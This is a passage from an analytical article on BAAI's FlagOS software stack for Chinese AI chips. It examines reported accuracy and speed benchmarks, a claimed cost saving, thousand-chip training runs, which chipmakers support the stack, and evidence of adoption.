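Errors too small to fail an operator test can add up over a model's layers, so FlagOS also tests complete models. In June 2026 it ran GLM-5.2, a Zhipu model with about 750 billion parameters, on MetaX's C550. FlagOS reported a score of 84.34% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, against 85.85% for the original version on Nvidia chips. The gap is three questions, small enough to be chance. A second test, of reasoning over long stories, was still running when FlagOS published the result.

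On speed, Lin told 高 that FlagOS had achieved gains of some tens of per cent on Chinese models including DeepSeek, GLM and MiniMax. The most detailed figures are for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which BAAI tested on Nvidia's H100 and on the 810E from T-Head, Alibaba's chip company. 中华网 reported how fast each user's answer appeared once the model had read the prompt:

| Chip | Simultaneous requests | Increase per request | Gain | Baseline |
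| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 32 | 31.7 tokens per second | 19.7% | Not stated |
| Nvidia H100 | 64 | 21.9 tokens per second | 18.0% | Not stated |
| T-Head 810E | 24 | 57.2 tokens per second | 83.1% | The chip's native SGLang path |
| T-Head 810E | 48 | 40.2 tokens per second | 91.5% | The chip's native SGLang path |

By these figures, the H100 went from about 161 to 193 tokens per second with 32 requests, and the 810E from about 69 to 126 with 24. The 810E probably gained more because its existing software left more room for improvement. The two chips ran the model in different number formats and under different loads, so the figures can't be used to compare the chips with each other.

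The H100 test used a coding task with prompts of 128,000 tokens, much of which the server had already processed and stored. It also used DSpark, a part of the model that drafts five tokens at a time, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. A company whose users send short, unrelated questions may see a different gain.

The results also don't show how much the shared kernels contributed, because BAAI combined FlagGems with FlagTree, FlagCX, and its SGLang operators and plugin. Measuring FlagGems' contribution would require rerunning the test with only the kernels changed.

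GLM-5.3-Flash had the largest reported gain. When BAAI replayed recorded work by AI agents on Huawei's older Ascend 910B, throughput rose from 8,520 to 17,360 tokens per second, a factor of 2.04. That count includes input tokens, even those for which the server reused stored results. Agents often resend a long history with each request, so the number of new tokens was much lower. In a separate test with 512,000 tokens of context, the model generated 60.9 tokens per second, close to the 61.1 that BAAI measured from the developer's own paid service, though the two systems were under different loads.

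### The claimed cost saving

BAAI also estimated the cost of serving GLM-5.3-Flash on rented 910B servers. With 256,000-token prompts, a million output tokens and the accompanying input would cost 59.27 yuan, 19.4% less than the 73.55 yuan the commercial service would charge. With 512,000-token prompts, the cost would be 104.53 yuan, 27.6% less than the commercial price of 144.31 yuan.

The estimate assumes that each server of eight chips rents for 16,500 yuan a month, that 93% of the input comes from stored results, and that the servers generating the answers are always full. For the longer prompts, four servers cost 66,000 yuan a month. If they handle four requests at once, each at 60.9 tokens per second, they produce 243.6 tokens per second, or about 631 million in a 30-day month. Dividing the rent by that output gives 104.53 yuan per million tokens, which matches BAAI's figure. The saving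 therefore requires four long requests to be running at every moment of the month.

Most services have quieter hours, and because rent stays the same when demand falls, the cost of each token rises. With 256,000-token prompts, the saving disappears once average output drops below 81% of the maximum (59.27 ÷ 73.55). At half the maximum, a million output tokens would cost 118.54 yuan, 61% more than the commercial price. With the longer prompts, the saving disappears below 72%.

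The comparison also sets BAAI's estimate, which counts only the rent, against the price of a commercial service, which has to cover staff, spare capacity and any profit. A company that rents its own servers would also have to pay engineers to run them. 中华网 itself advised readers to consider full operating costs before deciding.

FlagOS may still have made renting more attractive. If optimisation doubled throughput in this test, as it did in the agent test, the cost beforehand would have been about 121 yuan, well above the commercial price. But the workloads were different, and BAAI did not publish a cost for the earlier software, which would show how much of the saving comes from FlagOS.

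### Training on a thousand chips

Training is a harder test than serving, because a small numerical error can affect every later step. In March 2026, BAAI announced training runs with FlagOS on chips from Iluvatar, MetaX, Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads and Kunlunxin. The runs covered three types of model and five clusters of about a thousand chips each, some of which mixed chips from different makers. 纯钧 reported that the Hygon cluster trained a 32-billion-parameter image-and-text model. The MetaX cluster trained several large models, and the Moore Threads cluster trained a model for controlling robots. Moore Threads used its MTT S5000, according to GMT8 Press' *Moore's Thread* (2026).

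BAAI said the results of training language models on the six chips closely matched those from mainstream international hardware. The announcement included no training speeds or loss values, which measure a model's errors as it learns. Without them, outsiders can't tell how closely the runs matched or how long they took.

Other teams have published such figures. 凤凰网's *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026) describes how a group from Shenzhen further trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on about a thousand of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The run lasted more than 1,500 steps of 27 seconds each. The group reported a final loss of 0.2056 and a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 34.9%, which is the share of the chips' theoretical peak performance used for the model's own calculations. The article does not mention FlagOS.

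BAAI did publish MFU figures for a later project, a model that predicts how a robot's surroundings will change. According to 中华网, FlagOS sped up the model's three parts by about 2.3, 1.9 and 2.0 times, to MFUs of about 33%, 36% and 35%. If the hardware and the amount of calculation stayed the same, the three parts started at only 14% to 19%, so part of the gain came from a slow starting point. The shared kernels made attention about 1.4 times as fast. Some of the other improvements came from changes to the training program, such as giving every sequence a fixed length, which raised throughput by 19.7% and cut memory use by 29.5%. The report did not name the chip.

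## Which chipmakers have joined, and who uses FlagOS?

In July 2026 Lin said that FlagOS supported more than 30 AI chips from 20 makers, according to 环球网's *WAIC 2026｜全球机构共同推动人工智能开放计算“众智”合作，打造全球 AI 普惠算力生态底座* (2026). Chi and Xu (2026) reported in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, written for the state-run newspaper Global Times, that the total had reached 35 chips from 21 makers by December.

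FlagOS may support a company's chip even if the company's engineers wrote none of the code. A company that did write code may still give its customers different software.

### Support for each chipmaker

The documentation for FlagTree, FlagOS's compiler, gives the most detailed list of members. In September 2026 it listed backends for 17 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and 15 Chinese companies. The table covers ten of the Chinese companies. Its second and third columns come from FlagTree. The fourth shows whether a vLLM plugin guide that FlagOS published around May 2026 had instructions for the company's chips. The last covers FlagPrism, which 中华网 described in its report on version 2.2 and which is a tool for finding errors and slow steps in kernels.

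| Chipmaker | FlagTree backend since | FlagTree's language extensions | vLLM plugin guide | FlagPrism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei (Ascend) | June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moore Threads | March 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MetaX | June 2025 | Yes | To follow | No |
| Hygon | September 2025 | Yes | To follow | No |
| Kunlunxin | March 2025 | No | Not listed | No |
| Cambricon | July 2025 or earlier | No | Not listed | No |
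| Iluvatar CoreX | March 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | August 2026 | Yes | To follow | No |
| Enflame | December 2025 | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Tsingmicro | June 2025 | Yes | To follow | No |

The other five Chinese companies are Arm China, Huixi, SpacemiT, Sunrise and Alibaba's DAMO Academy. FlagTree's change log lists two backends from mid-2025 under the masked names "S***" and "T***", so some companies may have started earlier than the table shows.

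FlagGems has its own list of supported chips. An undated copy of its documentation on the code-hosting site GitCode shows full support for Cambricon, Hygon, Iluvatar, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Moore Threads, partial support for Huawei's Ascend, and support in progress for Tsingmicro.

At least four of the 21 chipmakers in the headline figure had no backend in FlagTree's September list. They may use their own version of Triton, which FlagGems allows, or may have joined later.

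FlagOS supports fewer chips for more demanding tasks. BAAI's operator speed tests for version 2.2 included chips from ten makers, and KernelGen can write kernels for nine chips. FlagOS has had a new model running on at most 12 chips within a day of the model's release. In June 2026, FlagOS's PyTorch plugin supported chips from only two Chinese makers, Huawei and MetaX.

### Who does the work

Lin's estimate of two to three weeks for one or two engineers covers only the framework plugins. Keeping the compiler current takes much longer. Hygon's FlagTree backend started on Triton 3.0 in September 2025 and reached version 3.6 in May 2026. MetaX's backend took a year to go from 3.1 to 3.6.

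The FlagOS community does some of that maintenance. In September 2026, contributors copied an improvement from the main Triton project into FlagTree. MetaX's backend still used an older version of the same code, so the change stopped it from compiling. The contributors, one of them with a BAAI email address, added a special case for MetaX. They tested the change on Nvidia's H20 and left the tests on MetaX's hardware to FlagTree's automated system. This single example isn't enough to tell how much code MetaX writes itself.

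Lin told 高 that many chipmakers no longer need to follow the whole process of adapting a model and can instead wait for the FlagOS community to finish, then announce support when the model comes out. A chipmaker's announcement is therefore weak evidence that its own engineers adapted the model.

There is less evidence that chipmakers supply FlagOS to their customers. For example, FlagOS's ready-made packages for running GLM-5.2 on MetaX and Moore Threads chips come from BAAI's server, so a customer can download one even if the chipmaker hasn't adopted FlagOS as its standard software.

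### Day-0 adaptation

Day-0 adaptation means getting a new model to run on a set of chips the day it is released. When DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026, the FlagOS project announced support the same day for chips from Nvidia and seven Chinese makers.

On 13 August Alibaba released Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model. FlagOS had it running that day on chips from nine makers, according to *阿里巴巴开源Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B，众智FlagOS社区同步完成多芯片适配*, a short item on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. The nine were Nvidia and all the companies in the table except Cambricon and Iluvatar. The item mentions accuracy and deployment checks but gives no scores or speeds.

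A first release may be incomplete. In June, FlagOS's first packages for GLM-5.2 covered four chips, from Moore Threads, T-Head, MetaX and Hygon. On Moore Threads' S5000, FlagOS reported a score of 67.2 for reasoning over long stories, compared with 69.2 for the original version on Nvidia chips, while the science test was still running.

The Moore Threads package also turns off five FlagGems operators, including matrix multiplication, sorting and cumulative sums. Its label lists FlagGems and the SGLang plugin but not FlagTree or FlagCX, while the label on FlagOS's MetaX package lists FlagGems, FlagTree and FlagCX. Two chips that both run a model "on FlagOS" may therefore share only part of the stack.

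### The chipmakers' own stacks

Several members of FlagOS are also making their own software open source. On 18 July 2026, T-Head released the full code of SAIL, the stack for its Zhenwu chips. T-Head said programmers could adapt SAIL to mainstream AI frameworks in less than seven days. *Alibaba targets Nvidia’s dominant software ecosystem with open-source AI stack* (Cao, 2026) described the release as part of a wider campaign that includes Huawei and Moore Threads. Huawei made CANN, its software platform for Ascend chips, open source in 2025.

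FlagTree added a backend for T-Head's chips seventeen days after T-Head opened SAIL. SAIL and FlagOS can coexist because FlagOS still needs each chipmaker's driver and runtime.

A chipmaker has good reasons to keep its own stack. Its engineers know the hardware best, can tune the operators that matter most to its customers and can support a new chip before anyone outside the company has one. FlagOS can supply less common operators, versions of new models and updates when frameworks change. Lin told Gao that this frees more of the chipmakers' engineers to design their next chips.

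The benefits and drawbacks of a shared stack probably differ between chipmakers. A small chipmaker may struggle to attract model developers on its own, so it gains a lot from a shared stack. Huawei already has close ties to several model developers, and a shared stack would make it easier for its customers to switch to a competitor's chips.

MiniMax's M4 model is one example of those ties. At its launch on 6 December 2026, a Huawei engineer explained how Ascend chips and MiniMax's models work together. He said Huawei had contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM that lets different chips connect to it. FlagOS's own vLLM plugin does a similar job.

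DeepSeek also supports Huawei's Ascend chips directly. On 1 December it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve models on them. Chi and Xu reported that, with inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and a single answer then appeared at 138 tokens per second. At off-peak prices, one Ascend card earned about 118 yuan an hour. These figures come from a live service, while FlagOS's main results on Ascend come from test workloads.

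### China Telecom and iSoftStone

China Telecom uses FlagOS for training and serving models. For training, it added FlagGems to an existing system that runs on Ascend chips with CANN and MindSpore, Huawei's AI framework. FlagGems replaced some of the native operators, while MindSpore still divided the work between chips. 中华网 reported that the team had tested the new operators in complete training runs, but gave no speeds.

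China Telecom also adapted its Xing4.0-29B-A4B model to ten chip platforms. Eight used the standard process, while the other two, Apple's M5 Pro and the Chinese P1 processor, used a smaller version of the model with 4-bit weights. The team replaced 12 operators and contributed the new versions to FlagGems and vLLM, so China Telecom is a contributor as well as a user.

In a test with long inputs and many simultaneous requests, the new operators cut the wait for the first token by 19.87% and raised generation speed by 26.32% compared with Nvidia's native operators. This suggests that the shared operators can be faster than Nvidia's on this model, but it doesn't show how much they help on the Chinese chips.

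China Telecom's largest recent project relied on Huawei's tools. In early December it released Xing4.1-Preview, a 285-billion-parameter model it trained on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips with MindSpore. Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei raised training throughput by 15% to 30%. In their article, Chi and Xu discuss FlagOS separately and do not say whether this run used FlagGems.

iSoftStone, a Chinese IT services company, connected FlagOS to its cloud platform and tested GLM-5.2 on four servers with Ascend 910C chips. Two servers read the prompts and two generated the answers. The team made five changes and measured the delay between one token and the next:

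| Measure | Before | After | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median delay, at the server and at the user's end | Not stated | Not stated | 14.53% |
| Delay exceeded by the slowest 1%, at the server | 83.82 ms | 66.35 ms | 20.84% |
| Delay exceeded by the slowest 1%, at the user's end | 138.56 ms | 118.73 ms | 14.31% |

Cutting the median delay by 14.53% makes a typical answer appear about 17% faster (1 ÷ 0.8547 = 1.17). 中华网 did not separate the effects of the five changes, so the shared kernels' contribution is unclear. It also did not report how many paying customers use the platform.

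### Public funding and teacher training

The Beijing Municipal Government's September 2026 list for the FlagOS acceleration plan contains 45 projects, 16 from companies and 29 from universities and research institutes. The company projects include iSoftStone's on hybrid cloud services and ModelBest's on its MiniCPM models.

The list includes two chipmakers, Huixi and 奕行智能, but none of the ten in the table above. Huixi has had a FlagTree backend since June 2026.

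All 16 company projects mention FlagOS in their titles, but only five of the other 29 do. Some of the academic projects concern sleep, animal behaviour or a virtual heart, and their titles don't show how they would use FlagOS. The list is therefore not a reliable count of users. Public funding also makes demand harder to judge, because some companies might not adopt FlagOS without the money. China Telecom and iSoftStone had results to present by mid-October, so they had probably started before the city published its list.

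BAAI is also promoting FlagOS abroad through teacher training. In April 2026 it worked with Peking University and the African Union's scientific research and innovation council to train 11 university teachers from Africa. A second course in October brought nearly 50 teachers from more than 30 countries to Beijing, with support from the United Nations Development Programme. According to 中华网, several teachers from the first group have since started FlagOS courses in their home countries and use BAAI's online platform for computing power.

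### Developers and outside researchers

FlagGems was accepted into the PyTorch Ecosystem in June 2025, which shows that people outside BAAI reviewed the project, but not how many people use it. The PyTorch Foundation and BAAI also already had ties, having hosted a conference together in Beijing 18 days before the announcement (PyTorch, 2025).

Activity on GitHub has grown from a small base. Users star a project to bookmark it or show approval, and fork (copy) it to change the code.

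| Date | FlagGems stars | FlagGems forks | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | 661 | 128 | Ecosyste.ms |
| November 2025 | 757 | 151 | FlagOS |
| April 2026 | 956 | 328 | FlagOS |

Between November and April, stars rose by 26% while forks more than doubled. A programming contest may explain much of the difference. *Over a Thousand Developers Pursue the Dream of Open Computing*, a press release on Tirto.id, describes a FlagOS contest that ran from January to June 2026 and included 20 tasks on FlagGems operators. Contestants would have had a reason to fork the code even if they did not use FlagGems in their own work.

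中华网 reported that version 2.2 brought 55% more code contributors and a fourfold increase in downloads. These growth rates are hard to interpret without the starting numbers.

In late June 2026, Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, showed 130 downloads over the previous month for the MetaX version of GLM-5.2 and 39 for the Moore Threads version. Both counts understate use, because FlagOS built the packages only in mid-June and its instructions send users to ModelScope, a Chinese site whose downloads Hugging Face doesn't count. Few people could run either version, since the Moore Threads version needs two servers and the MetaX version needs four.

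*Trident* (2026), a paper by outside researchers on running Triton kernels from PyTorch with less overhead, used 21 FlagGems operators as test cases and called the library "widely used". However, the tests ran on Nvidia's H800, where FlagGems' portability doesn't matter.

Meta's work on its MTIA chip is weaker evidence of adoption. *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites FlagGems once, as an example of a library that developers wrote quickly in Triton. Meta built its own compiler for the chip and does not report using FlagGems. Its experience still supports the idea of sharing Triton code, because 11 of the 16 kernels it moved from GPUs to MTIA were directly portable. The other five needed changes, some minor.

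### Awareness and other obstacles

Lin sees lack of awareness as the main obstacle. She told 高 that only a fairly small circle in the industry understood what FlagOS could do. Fewer than a thousand GitHub stars in April 2026 would fit that view.

FlagOS might also help put idle hardware to use. According to a 2025 plan from China's industry ministry, cited by 环球网, small and medium-sized computing centres used only 10% to 15% of their capacity. Some owners may not know that newer models can run on their chips. But a centre can also be idle because it has too few customers or its chips are too slow, and better software would not necessarily solve either problem.

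The largest companies appear to use FlagOS where it helps and their own or Huawei's tools elsewhere. China Telecom has contributed operators to FlagOS but relies on Huawei's MindSpore for training. T-Head works with FlagOS but chose to open its own stack. Both companies know FlagOS, so lack of awareness is a poor explanation for their choices.

FlagOS also still has technical limits. The Moore Threads package for GLM-5.2 had to leave out FlagGems' matrix multiplication, and the vLLM plugin guide did not yet have instructions for four of the seven Chinese chipmakers it listed. A developer who tried FlagOS on one of those chips in the spring could have given up for practical reasons.

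Publicity could make more developers aware of FlagOS, but it would not by itself end their dependence on CUDA. A team with working CUDA code and Nvidia chips would have to retest its models and learn to fix unfamiliar errors if it switched, so it would need a cheaper or more readily available chip to make the work worthwhile.
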